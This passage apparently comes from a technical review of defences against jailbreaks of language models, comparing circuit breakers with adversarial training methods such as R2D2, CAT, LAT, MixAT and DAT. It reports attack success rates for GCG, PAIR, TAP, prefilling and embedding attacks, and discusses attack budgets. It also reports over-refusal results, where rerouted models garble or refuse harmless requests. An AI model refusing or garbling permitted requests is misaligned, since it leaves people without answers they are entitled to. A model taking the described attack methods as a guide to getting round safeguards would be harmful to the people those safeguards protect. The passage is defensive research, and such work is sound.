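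The right activations are harder to find in a model that already refuses well. In Llama 3, a harmful request may produce activations associated with refusal even if a harmful answer follows. The group therefore gave Llama 3 harmful answers without the requests, and added refusals to the retain set to preserve them during training. Omitting the requests cut the average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered the average further, to 0.6%, but the model lost some general ability.

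### The losses and their changing weights

Let $h$ be the original model's activation at one token, and $h'$ the activation of the model in training at the same token. The rerouting loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ applies to the circuit-breaker set and the retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ to the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\Big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_r=\|h-h'\|_2$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two activations. Taking the maximum of zero and a number is the function that machine-learning papers call ReLU. One update has four steps:

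1. The program draws a batch from each set and runs both batches through the frozen original model and the model in training.
2. It reads the activations at layers 10 and 20. For the circuit-breaker set, it uses the tokens of the request as well as those of the answer.
3. It computes the total loss, $c_s\mathcal{L}_s+c_r\mathcal{L}_r$.
4. It updates small matrices added to the layers up to layer 20 and leaves the original weights alone.

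The two weights change over the run. At step $t$ of $T$,

$$c_s=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big),\qquad c_r=\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}.$$

For Mistral, $\alpha$ was 5 and $T$ was 150. The weight on the rerouting loss therefore falls from 5 to 3.75 halfway through training and 2.5 at the end, while the weight on the retain loss rises from 0 to 1.25 and then 2.5. Training mainly disrupts the harmful activations at first, then puts more weight on preserving the ordinary ones. A run took 20 minutes on one A100 GPU, compared with 16 hours on eight for R2D2.

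A two-dimensional example shows how each loss depends on the new activation. Suppose the original activation is $h=(3,4)$, which has length 5. The table gives the rerouting loss for several new activations, and the last column gives the retain loss each would have if the text came from the retain set.

| New activation $h'$ | Cosine | Rerouting loss | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
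| (6, 8) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 | 10 |

Doubling the activation from (3, 4) to (6, 8) doesn't lower the rerouting loss, because the loss depends only on direction. The loss reaches zero when the activation is at a right angle to the original, and turning it further, to (−3, −4), doesn't lower the loss any more. Before training, $h'$ equals $h$, and the slope of the cosine there is exactly zero, so presumably rounding errors start the training.

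The rerouting loss pushes the model's activation away from the original harmful one, towards a right angle, but doesn't specify which perpendicular direction it should take. In two dimensions, only two directions are at right angles to (3, 4). In Mistral 7B, an activation has 4,096 numbers, which leaves 4,095 dimensions at right angles to it. Since the loss doesn't select any of them, it doesn't teach the model to refuse. Zou and colleagues report that under attack the model commonly starts a harmful answer and then switches to meaningless text.

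An alternative loss sends the activations in a random direction. On Llama 3, the version of this loss that worked gave an average attack success rate of 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral, random directions made the model slightly more robust but less capable.

### Whether rerouting is adversarial training

Zou and colleagues present rerouting as an alternative to adversarial training, which they argue fixes weaknesses to particular attacks but often fails against new ones. Harmful outputs are easier to define in advance than attacks, so they train on those outputs without running any attacks. Later work mostly accepts this classification. *RefusalGuard* (2026) and *JPU* (2026) both class circuit breakers as a representation-based defence.

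Researchers also test rerouted and adversarially trained models against the same attacks, which can make rerouting look like another kind of adversarial training. Adversarial training can also be classified as a representation method. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) discusses R2D2 under representation engineering, the study and control of concepts in hidden activations, but elsewhere cites it as adversarial training.

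The min-max objective requires an inner search for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. Rerouting minimises

$$\min_\theta\; c_s\,\mathcal{L}_s(x_s)+c_r\,\mathcal{L}_r(x_r),$$

where $x_s$ and $x_r$ come from the two sets, and there is no $\delta$ in it. The objective fits the min-max form only if the perturbation set $T(x)$ contains a single option, which is to change nothing. By that standard, all training would be adversarial.

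Even if the harmful answers are treated as the attack, they don't meet the two requirements that Xhonneux and colleagues set. Giving Llama 3 a harmful answer with no request does resemble a prefilling attack, but the answers aren't online, because they stay fixed as the model changes, and they aren't worst-case, because nobody searched for the ones that would do this model most harm. The wider definition from Dékány and colleagues includes attacks made in advance, but it also involves teaching the model to refuse them, which the rerouting loss doesn't do.

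Zou and colleagues are therefore right to call rerouting an alternative to adversarial training. It is still reasonable to compare it with R2D2, but the comparison only shows which of the two methods did better. It doesn't measure how much versions of adversarial training differ from one another.

### How far rerouting is independent of the attack

The argument for skipping the search assumes that a model passes through much the same harmful activations whichever attack is used. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*. They reformatted the requests and answers for 159 HarmBench behaviours, using random capital letters and translations into five languages. They measured how far circuit breakers had moved the activations for each altered text, as a fraction of the movement for the original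 text, and kept the lowest fraction for each behaviour. These lowest fractions averaged 0.63 by ordinary distance and 0.49 by cosine distance. Rerouting was therefore only about half to two-thirds as strong for the least favourable format, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the harmful state doesn't depend on the input.

Zou and colleagues found that when they trained on one category of harm at a time, the model resisted that category well and others less reliably, depending on how similar they were to the trained one. When they supplied a harmful opening with normal spelling, Mistral's activations diverged while the model was still processing the opening, but when one key word was spelled unusually, they diverged only after it had started generating text. Although the loss uses no attacks, the group chose its training settings using stored attacks from HarmBench's validation set,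 so attacks did influence the finished method.

A comparison with a much simpler defence suggests that a lot of rerouting's benefit comes from its training data. The group trained a small classifier to tell the activations of the two sets apart and stopped the model whenever the classifier flagged a token. On Mistral, this reduced the average ASR over five tests from 80.6% to 14.3%, while rerouting reduced it to 11.2%. The attacks did not target the classifier, however, so it would probably do worse against an attacker who knew about it.

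### The 2024 results and the R2D2 baseline

The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) in percent from the original evaluation. Prefilling, the embedding attack and the hidden-layer attack require more control than an ordinary chat user has. The hidden-layer attack shifts the model's activations along directions associated with harmful output.

| Test attack | Mistral, refusal-trained | R2D2 | Mistral, rerouted | Llama 3, refusal-trained | Llama 3, rerouted |
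|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Human jailbreaks | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP (transferred) | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translation | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
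| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Hidden-layer attack | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Rerouting reduced the average by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama 3, and MT-Bench scores barely changed (from 7.60 to 7.53 and from 8.05 to 8.00). The method also worked outside plain chat after the group added suitable training data. On a model that accepts images, the success rate of attacks using images altered by projected gradient descent fell from 91.0% to 14.3%. In a test of AI agents where the attacker forces the model to begin a call to a software function, harmful calls fell from 82% to 14%.

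The comparison with adversarial training is much weaker evidence, because R2D2 and the rerouted model differ in their starting point and training data as well as in the method. R2D2 started from a Mistral base model, and its developers used only supervised fine-tuning, according to the table's caption. Zou and colleagues label the R2D2 column "Adv Trained" and place it under the heading for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which could suggest that R2D2 is an adversarially trained version of that model.

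R2D2 is also only one version of adversarial training. It was trained on GCG suffixes, and GCG succeeds less often against it than against rerouting (7.8% versus 11.2%). Most of its disadvantage comes from attacks such as TAP and prefilling, which its training never simulated. We therefore can't infer from its 31.7% on this mix of tests how continuous adversarial training (CAT) or latent adversarial training (LAT) would have done from the same Mistral model.

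The claim about capability has the same problem. Zou and colleagues attribute a drop of over 8% on MT-Bench to adversarial training. In their table, R2D2 scores 6.00 and the refusal-trained Mistral scores 7.60, a gap of 21%. Neither figure measures how much adversarial training lowers the score, because R2D2 was not trained from that Mistral model.

Yousefpour and colleagues later ran the released models through eight tests they chose. The average attack success rate was 23.1% against R2D2 and 11.7% against the rerouted Mistral, so the gap shrank from 22 points to 11. They also trained their own rerouted model on different data. Its average was 19.2%, only four points better than R2D2's, and GCG succeeded against it 25.0% of the time, compared with 9.4% for the released rerouted model. The robustness that rerouting produces evidently also depends on how it is done. Yousefpour and colleagues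 had a competing method to promote, so they may not have tuned their rerouted model as carefully as rerouting's inventors would have, but that wouldn't explain the released model's smaller lead.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, used a stronger embedding-space attack and reached an attack success rate of 100% on both released models. They caution that such attacks are unrealistically strong for proprietary models and matter mostly for models with public weights. They add that the weakness is not unique to circuit breakers.

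The choice of judge matters more than usual for rerouted models, because their answers can begin harmfully and end in nonsense. Simko and colleagues noticed that the HarmBench classifier often classifies an answer by its opening. Their embedding attacks on the rerouted Llama 3 succeeded on 90% of requests according to this classifier, but on 29% according to StrongREJECT, which scores how useful the whole answer is.

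### XSTest and garbled answers

The retain set included XSTest, so a good XSTest score for the released models is close to a score on training data. Zou and colleagues instead measured refusals on 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and counted garbled answers as refusals. With circuit breakers, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3. R2D2 refused 10.6% of the requests.

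Yousefpour and colleagues later ran XSTest on the released circuit-breaker version of Llama 3. It answered 85.8% of the harmless requests, about the same as the original model's 85.1%. On harmless requests from WildJailbreak, however, the share fell from 92.0% to 52.4%. Training on XSTest may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests also differ in style. Still, judging by XSTest alone, rerouting would not have appeared to make the model refuse more harmless requests. Yousefpour and colleagues' own rerouted model answered 89.2% of the WildJailbreak requests, but that result has a similar flaw, because part of the model's training data came from WildJailbreak.

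*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) shows that refusal counts can be badly misleading. It reports how many answers were gibberish on OR-Bench, another collection of harmless requests that look harmful. Circuit breakers garbled 77.1% of Llama 3's answers and 22.1% of Mistral's. Llama 3's measured over-refusal rate fell by 48.6 points, presumably because garbled answers don't register as refusals, though they are no more useful to the person asking. The MT-Bench score dropped by only 0.18 and XSTest results barely changed. These findings are compatible with the low WildChat figures if rerouting garbles answers to requests that sound dangerous but mostly doesn't affect everyday ones.

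### Successors since 2025

Newer methods mostly try to fix gaps left by the cosine loss. RepBend, from Yousefpour and colleagues, pushes harmful activations away from their old positions and makes them resemble one another, which should lead to consistent refusals. It averaged 3.1% on Llama 3 across the eight tests, against 8.0% for the released circuit-breaker model. Yousefpour and colleagues report little loss of ability, but Simko and colleagues found that the released RepBend model's score on school mathematics fell from 75% to 49%.

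*X-Boundary*, by Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), keeps both of the original losses and adds a third, which pushes the activations for refusals and those for harmless but sensitive answers towards right angles with each other. The group compared it with ordinary rerouting on Llama 3, using harmful requests from multi-turn jailbreaks in the training data for both. Both methods cut the success rate of ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack, from 58.5% to 16.5%. But ordinary rerouting raised over-refusal on XSTest from 6.8% to 23.6%, while X-Boundary raised it only to 8.4%. These runs also bring rerouting a little closer to adversarial training in the wide sense, because some of the harmful text now comes from attacks.

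AnchorRep trains a model to organise harmful prompts differently from a second, frozen model, so that attacks developed on one model are less likely to work on another. Other losses steer harmful prompts towards refusal and preserve ordinary behaviour. GCG suffixes from other models succeeded at most 1.1% of the time, about the same as against circuit breakers, but AnchorRep garbled none of the OR-Bench answers. Without the repulsion between models, the attack success rate on Mistral was still zero, but over-refusal rose by 32 points. So although Wertheizer and colleagues call the repulsion the core of the defence, it seems to have protected usefulness, while the other losses provided enough robustness by themselves. TAP, which rewrites the whole prompt, still succeeded 42% of the time against the defended Llama 3, compared with 50% against the undefended model.

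Simko and colleagues came closest to adversarial training. They show that the circuit-breaker loss is a special case of a triplet loss, which compares distances between activations. The triplet loss pulls each harmful activation towards the average of the new harmful activations and away from its original position. It also keeps harmless activations close to their original positions and away from that average. In one version, they insert a small attack module at a random layer, train it to make harmful answers likely, and retrain it periodically as the model changes. This version has the inner search that rerouting lacks and fits the min-max objective about as well as CAT does.

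The two versions allow a rare comparison of the same kind of loss with and without an attack, but the results on Llama 3 are mixed. In embedding attacks on 41 requests, adding the attack module reduced the number of successes from five to two when scored with StrongREJECT, but increased it from 27 to 31 when scored with HarmBench. Against a stronger variant of GCG, successes rose from none to three out of 80 when scored with HarmBench. Simko and colleagues conclude that the version with the attack module performs best overall, but the differences are only a few requests, and some favor the version without the module, so they are too small to support that conclusion.

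## What an attack budget is and how it changes the result

Simko and colleagues compared training with and without an attack. An attack can also be made stronger or weaker by adjusting its attack budget, the limits on what the attack may change and how long it may search.

### What the budget covers

The budget limits the size of the change, such as the number of tokens in a suffix or how far the attack may shift an embedding or a hidden activation. It can also limit the search, for example to a certain number of GCG or gradient steps. Developers also decide how many different prompts the model will see and whether to generate new attacks as the model changes.

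Two recent procedures set several of these limits at once. MixAT applies CAT's embedding attack to both plain requests and persuasive paraphrases. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) introduces distributional adversarial training (DAT), which applies a similar embedding attack to prompts from a diffusion language model. Such a model can start from a harmful answer and fill in a prompt that would lead to it.

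| Training | What the attack may change | How hard it searches | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | A suffix of tokens | 5 GCG steps per visit to a stored prompt | At each visit |
| GCG training by Fu and colleagues | A suffix of 5 to 50 tokens | 150 GCG steps | During training |
| CAT | Each embedding, by 5% to 10% of the average length | 10 gradient steps | At every update |
| Targeted LAT | Activations at four layers, each with its own radius | Projected gradient descent | At every update |
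| MixAT | The wording (40 persuasion strategies) and each embedding | 10 gradient steps | At every update |
| DAT | The wording (16 prompts per harmful behaviour) and each embedding, with no radius | 20 or 40 gradient steps | Prompts never, embeddings at every update |

### Why the units have no common scale

CAT's radius can't be converted into an equivalent suffix length, such as 20 tokens, because CAT shifts existing embeddings while a suffix adds new ones. Since each attack can make changes the other can't, the two budgets can't be ranked by size.

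Budgets counted in the same unit may still not be comparable. Fu and colleagues run 150 GCG steps per attack, 30 times as many as R2D2's five, but they test less than four times as many token swaps. Their attack tests 64 swaps per step, or 9,600 in total. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes for R2D2's five steps, which fits 512 swaps per step plus one pass for the gradient, or 2,560 swaps in total. Radii are also hard to compare, because a shift of a given length may do more damage at one layer than at another. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their radii by trying several values.

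The limits on suffix length and search steps also interact. Fu and colleagues kept the search at 150 steps for every suffix length, so a suffix of five tokens got 30 steps per token and a suffix of 50 tokens got three. With the longer suffix, the attacker has far more options but searches each position less thoroughly.

One could compare the strength of attacks by how much each raises the probability of a harmful answer on the same model. But two equally strong attacks may expose different weaknesses, so training on them may teach the model different things. Most papers compare procedures by compute, which is easier to measure.

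### Passes, hours and dollars

Researchers usually measure an attack budget by adding up forward passes, which run text through the model, and backward passes, which compute gradients. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 passes for one R2D2 attack and 20 for one CAT or CAPO attack. For whole training runs, they give about 165.6 million passes for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. Their claim that R2D2 takes 299 times as much compute is relative to CAPO, and the same figures give a ratio of 708 relative to CAT.

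Sheshadri and colleagues counted the same way but used refusal training without attacks as their unit. R2D2 came to 6,558 units and training with embedding attacks to nine, a ratio of 729, which is close to the 708 for CAT. The figures of 299 and 6,558 for R2D2 therefore differ mainly because they use different baselines.

The ratios shrink when researchers measure time or money:

| Measure | R2D2 compared with | Ratio |
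|---|---|---|
| Passes for one attack | CAT or CAPO | 128.5 |
| Passes for the whole run | CAPO | 299 |
| Passes for the whole run | CAT | 708 |
| Passes for the whole run | Embedding and hidden-layer attacks | 729 |
| Seconds per update on one A100 | CAT | 490 |
| GPU-hours for the whole run | Embedding and hidden-layer attacks | About 36 |
| Dollars for the whole run | CAT | 9.6 |

Counting passes exaggerates the difference in running time between GCG and CAT because it doesn't account for parallel processing. A GPU can test many of GCG's token swaps at once, but CAT's ten steps have to run in sequence because each starts where the last one ended.

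The pass count for R2D2 may also be too high. The total corresponds to about 32 attacks at each of 2,000 updates, but *HarmBench* describes eight. With eight, the attacks would take about 41 million passes, or 176 times CAT's total. That is closer to the measured ratio of GPU-hours but still well above it.

The timings per update don't match the full runs either. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds for one R2D2 update and 3.2 seconds for one CAT update. At those rates, 2,000 R2D2 updates would take 871 hours on one A100, but *HarmBench* reports 16 hours on eight. A whole CAT run would take about 42 minutes, but Dékány and colleagues needed almost seven hours on two A100s. Both discrepancies make the gap in compute between R2D2 and CAT look larger than it was in practice.

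Dékány and colleagues give the following costs for Zephyr 7B. They took the R2D2 figures from *HarmBench* and did not repeat the run.

| Training | Hardware | Time | Updates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 8 A100s | 16 h | 2,000 | $192.0 |
| CAT | 2 A100s | 6 h 40 min | 760 | $20.0 |
| LAT | 1 H200 | 1 h 40 min | 100 | $8.3 |
| PAP-AT | 2 A100s | 2 h 50 min | 300 | $8.9 |
| MixAT | 2 A100s | 4 h | 300 | $11.2 |
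| MixAT | 1 H200 | 2 h 5 min | 300 | $10.6 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 1 H200 | 16 h | 300 | $80.2 |

Prices depend on the hardware and the length of the run as well as on the attack. Training Llama 3 8B with MixAT cost $21.9 on three A100s and $8.3 on one H200. CAT probably cost more than LAT mostly because it ran for 760 updates instead of 100. Searching for suffixes is also expensive. In the last row's run, only a tenth of the training samples had GCG suffixes, each from 100 steps of search, yet training took nearly eight times as long.

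A compute figure can only partly replace a description of the budget because it doesn't show what the attack covers. Sheshadri and colleagues report the same ninefold increase in compute for embedding attacks alone and for embedding attacks combined with attacks on four hidden layers, even though the combined attack can do much more. The figures are presumably the same because one backward pass supplies the gradients for the embeddings and the hidden layers.

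A count of training passes can also leave out work done before training. For DAT, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, tested them all on the target model and kept 1,600 for training. More compute also doesn't reliably make a model more robust. On Zephyr, CAT used almost twice as much compute as MixAT, but at least one attack succeeded on 67.5% of requests against the CAT model, compared with 15% against the MixAT model.

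### Training on short suffixes against long ones

Longer suffixes give an attacker more options. Fu and colleagues argue that a model can learn to resist suffixes of length $M$ by training on much shorter ones, whose length need only grow in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$.

Their proof uses the same simplified model as the ER-CAT paper and also minimises an upper bound on the training loss. Here the attacker adds $M$ examples after the prompt's $N$ worked examples and may shift each added example's input by up to $\epsilon$.

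The case of one-dimensional inputs with variance 1 shows where the square root comes from. Training on suffixes of length $M_{\text{train}}$ gives the model the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{\Gamma+\epsilon^2\psi(M_{\text{train}})},\qquad \psi(M)=\frac{M^2}{(N+M)^2},$$

where $\Gamma$ is close to 1 for long prompts. The weight sets how strongly the model's prediction depends on the examples. A test attack of length $M_{\text{test}}$ then contributes an amount proportional to $w^2\epsilon^2\psi(M_{\text{test}})$ to the bound on the squared error. When the attack term dominates, $w$ shrinks roughly as $1/M_{\text{train}}^2$. The error depends on $w^2$, so the training length enters to the fourth power and the test length only to the second. For inputs with $d$ dimensions, the full result is

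$$R\;\le\;C_1N^2\left(\frac{M_{\text{test}}}{M_{\text{train}}^{2}}\right)^{2}+C_2\,d+C_3\,\frac{d^2}{N},$$

where $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are constants.

Suppose the training suffixes have 20 tokens and the attacker uses 100. The fraction in brackets is $100/20^2=0.25$. If the attacker moves to 400 tokens, training on 40-token suffixes keeps the fraction at $400/40^2=0.25$, so doubling the training length offsets a fourfold increase in the attacker's suffix length.

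Under this bound, as under the one for ER-CAT, a model can become robust by shrinking its predictions towards zero. The first term also overstates the danger of very long suffixes, because $\psi$ levels off. With $N=20$, going from 20 to 120 added examples multiplies $M^2$ by 36 but raises $\psi$ only from 0.25 to 0.73. In this simplified model, very long suffixes help the attacker little, even without the square-root rule.

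Fu and colleagues tested the idea on five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model for each of six suffix lengths, from 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked every version with eight lengths, from 5 to 120. When the test attack was GCG, the correlation between the attack success rate (ASR) and $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ was above 0.7 on all five models. The relationship was less consistent for other suffix attacks, and on Llama 3 it was statistically significant only for GCG. The researchers attribute some of the missing correlations to attacks that almost never succeeded after training, whatever the length.

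These correlations don't show that the square root is the right form, because any measure that rises with the test length and falls with the training length would probably correlate with ASR too. The 48 data points for each model and attack also come from only six trained versions of the model, so they are not independent, and the reported p-values are too small.

A separate comparison in the same paper fits the square-root relationship poorly. Against Mistral trained on 20-token suffixes, GCG succeeded on between 6% and 11% of requests at all eight test lengths, with no steady rise. Against Llama 3 with the same training, the rate fell from 5% with five-token suffixes to 1% with 120-token suffixes. Short training suffixes still protected both models against long test suffixes. Training on shorter suffixes was also faster, taking 13.8 hours for Vicuna with 20 tokens and 20.4 hours with 50.

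The study mostly concerns suffixes, but it also includes two attacks that don't use them, PAIR and DeepInception (a fixed role-play template). The table gives their ASR in percent for each training suffix length.

| Test attack | Model | Untrained | 5 tokens | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna 7B | 84 | 53 | 48 | 42 | 50 | 44 | 55 |
| PAIR | Qwen2.5 7B | 71 | 20 | 17 | 25 | 19 | 24 | 26 |
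| DeepInception | Vicuna 7B | 76 | 39 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training against suffixes of only five tokens made PAIR much less successful, but training against longer ones brought no meaningful further improvement. The comparison went straight from untrained models to adversarially trained ones, with no refusal training in between, so some of the initial drop in PAIR's success may come from learning to refuse harmful requests at all. Beyond five tokens, a larger suffix budget seems not to help against an attacker who rewrites the prompt.

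### Perturbation radius and inner steps

For embedding attacks, a larger radius tends to make a model more robust but less useful. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma 2B with CAPO, using radii from 0.00125 to 0.3 and different values of $\beta$, which sets how strongly the model is trained to prefer refusal. Larger radii made it harder for GCG to lower its loss but also reduced MMLU scores. The results ranged from a robust model with no useful ability left to one that was slightly more capable than the original model but less robust.

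The number of search steps mattered less than the radius. Replacing CAPO's ten steps with a single step as large as the radius left robustness about the same and slightly worsened its trade-off with usefulness. For this procedure, the radius is therefore more informative to report than the number of steps, even though the number of steps has far more influence on the compute required.

Hu and colleagues removed the radius to have one fewer setting to tune. Their configuration lists it as 10 million, which is effectively no limit. The attack on Llama 3 takes 20 steps and the attack on Qwen2.5 14B takes 40. If DAT keeps CAT's signed steps of size $\alpha$, then after $K$ steps

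$$\|\delta_i\|_2\le K\alpha\sqrt{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of entries in the embedding. The attack still has a limit, but the limit now depends on the number of steps. In CAT, extra steps search the same region more thoroughly. In DAT, they also enlarge the region, so doubling them doubles the largest possible shift. "Ten steps" and "20 steps" are therefore not two points on one scale.

The DAT paper doesn't isolate the effect of removing the radius, because Hu and colleagues also removed CAT's loss cut-offs and changed how training preserves ordinary behaviour. They made the same three changes to their CAT baseline. That baseline shows that a wider embedding attack can't replace a wider range of prompts. On Llama 3, prompts from the diffusion model still succeeded on 88% of requests against CAT without a radius, compared with 32% against DAT.

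### Number and quality of prompts

Hu and colleagues also increased the number of training prompts per harmful behaviour from one to 16. On Llama 3, this lowered the success rate of their strongest test attack from 54% to 22%. That attack, called inpainting, takes prompts from a diffusion model and tries them on the target. The share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered stayed around 40%, so a general increase in refusals probably doesn't explain the improvement. They say they matched the number of parameter updates across their trained models, which suggests that the variety of prompts helped, and not just longer training.

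The paper's main results give 32%, not 22%, for a model with 16 prompts per behaviour. The 22% figure matches a comparison in which the researchers adjusted the models to answer the same number of harmless requests, so the two figures probably come from models with different settings. The main model answered 46.4% of the XSTest requests, slightly more than the models in the experiment on the number of prompts.

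The choice of prompts mattered as much as their number. Hu and colleagues ranked 1,000 generated prompts per behaviour by how well they worked against the undefended model. Inpainting succeeded 61% of the time against a model trained on the 16 least effective prompts, but 54% of the time against one trained on only the most effective prompt. The number of prompts is therefore a poor measure of how strong the training was.

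These results all concern inpainting, which uses the same kind of generator as the training prompts. They show that more prompts of one kind improve resistance to that kind, which is weaker than showing that they improve coverage of natural language in general. Hu and colleagues support the broader claim with a theorem. If the absolute value of the robust loss never exceeds $M$, and the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on average (in total variation distance), then the training risk and the true risk differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$. But this bound is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is small, and the experiments don't measure $\varepsilon$. The theorem also doesn't establish how many prompts one must sample.

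### Attacks made once and attacks renewed

Dékány and colleagues measured the effect of renewing the attacks during training by comparing MixAT with a static version, for which they generated every attack on the original model. According to the paper's text, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds (the worst-case ASR) was higher with the static version, rising from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3.

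Their detailed results differ slightly, giving 15% and 25% for Zephyr and 25% and 55% for Llama 3. The main results also give 15% for the ordinary Zephyr model. The lower figures probably leave out human-written jailbreaks, since a separate table without them lists 12.5% for the same kind of model. The discrepancy doesn't affect the direction of the result.

| Test | Zephyr, renewed | Zephyr, static | Llama 3, renewed | Llama 3, static |
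|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (ASR, %) | 0 | 20 | 2.5 | 30 |
| TAP (ASR, %) | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| GCG (ASR, %) | 12.5 | 10 | 22.5 | 40 |
| Human jailbreaks (ASR, %) | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | 25 |
| Worst case (ASR, %) | 15 | 25 | 25 | 55 |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered (%) | 74.0 | 73.6 | 40.0 | 56.0 |

The tests used 40 requests, so the worst-case difference is four requests on Zephyr and 12 on Llama 3. The Llama 3 difference is harder to interpret because the model with renewed attacks answered far fewer harmless requests than the static one, so part of its advantage may come from refusing more requests of every kind. On Zephyr, the two models answered almost the same share of harmless requests, and the clearest gain was against PAIR.

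MixAT picks its paraphrases at random, so only its embedding shifts adapt to the model. The static model's weakness therefore probably comes mainly from embedding shifts that no longer worked against it. DAT keeps its prompts fixed but renews its embedding shifts at every update, so it could be called either "static" or "dynamic". A useful description has to say when each part of the attack is renewed.

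### More training and larger models

Longer training has no clear effect in the available comparisons. Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr with CAT for two and for five passes through the data. The worst-case ASR was 75% after the shorter run and 67.5% after the longer one, but repeated tests of a single CAT model varied by much more than this. Persuasive paraphrases succeeded less often after the longer run (25% instead of 47.5%), while PAIR succeeded more often (55% instead of 25%).

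Training cost rises roughly in proportion to model size. CAT cost $20 for Zephyr 7B and $113 for Qwen2.5 32B, while MixAT cost about $11 and $53. Robustness does not change as simply with size. The two Qwen models give the best comparison because they belong to the same family and went through the same procedures. The table gives worst-case ASR in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
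|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| CAT | 92.5 | 82.5 |
| PAP-AT | 85 | 100 |
| MixAT | 15 | 7.5 |

CAT did better on the larger, 32-billion-parameter model by four requests out of 40, and MixAT did better by three. PAP-AT did worse, with PAIR succeeding against it on 92.5% of requests, compared with 50% on the smaller model. Two model sizes and 40 requests are too few to establish a trend for any of the procedures. PAP-AT and MixAT also used 300 updates at both sizes, and a larger model may need a different number to change by the same amount.

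## The same models and tests under different training attacks

To isolate the effect of the training attack, researchers have to change the attack while keeping the starting model and the tests the same. *MixAT*, by Dékány and colleagues, comes fairly close to this. It compares several versions of adversarial training on Zephyr 7B using the same tests, and repeats part of the comparison on five other models.

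### Training attacks and test attacks on Zephyr 7B

The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) in percent on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request counts for 2.5 points. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that each model answered. Dékány and colleagues retrained CAT and both LAT models with the original code.

| Training | Direct request | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG | Human jailbreaks | Worst case | XSTest answered |
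|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 87.5 | 85 | 97.5 | 90 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 7.5 | 65 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 45 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT | 0 | 25 | 27.5 | 55 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| PAP-AT | 17.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 2.5 | 55 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| LAT, penalty on drift | 10 | 62.5 | 85 | 85 | 37.5 | 45 | 80 | 97.5 | 93.2 |
| LAT, training on harmless chat | 5 | 30 | 30 | 27.5 | 2.5 | 20 | 15 | 52.5 | 38.4 |

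R2D2 and PAP-AT have the same worst-case ASR, with at least one attack succeeding against each model on 31 of the 40 requests. But the attacks that succeeded were different. GCG never succeeded against R2D2, which was trained on GCG suffixes, but it succeeded 55% of the time against PAP-AT. Persuasive paraphrases (PAP) succeeded 65% of the time against R2D2 but 2.5% of the time against PAP-AT. The average ASRs over the seven tests, 21.1% and 22.1%, also obscure this difference. R2D2 is also much less useful than PAP-AT, since it refused two thirds of the harmless XSTest requests and PAP-AT refused few of them.

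Of the three models, R2D2 is the most robust against GCG and PAIR, PAP-AT does best against PAP and TAP, and CAT does best on the other three tests. A benchmark could therefore rank any of these models first, depending on which attacks it includes. R2D2 is the hardest to compare with the others because it started from a different model and its scores against PAIR and TAP here are far lower than in *HarmBench*.

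Training on ordinary-language paraphrases protected PAP-AT against TAP and PAIR, which also attack in ordinary language, but human-written jailbreaks still succeeded 57.5% of the time. They never succeeded against CAT, which was trained on no jailbreak text. Human jailbreaks often paste the plain request into a long template, and PAP-AT trains only on paraphrases, so it may not have learned to recognise the plain request. Direct requests succeeded against PAP-AT 17.5% of the time, which fits this explanation.

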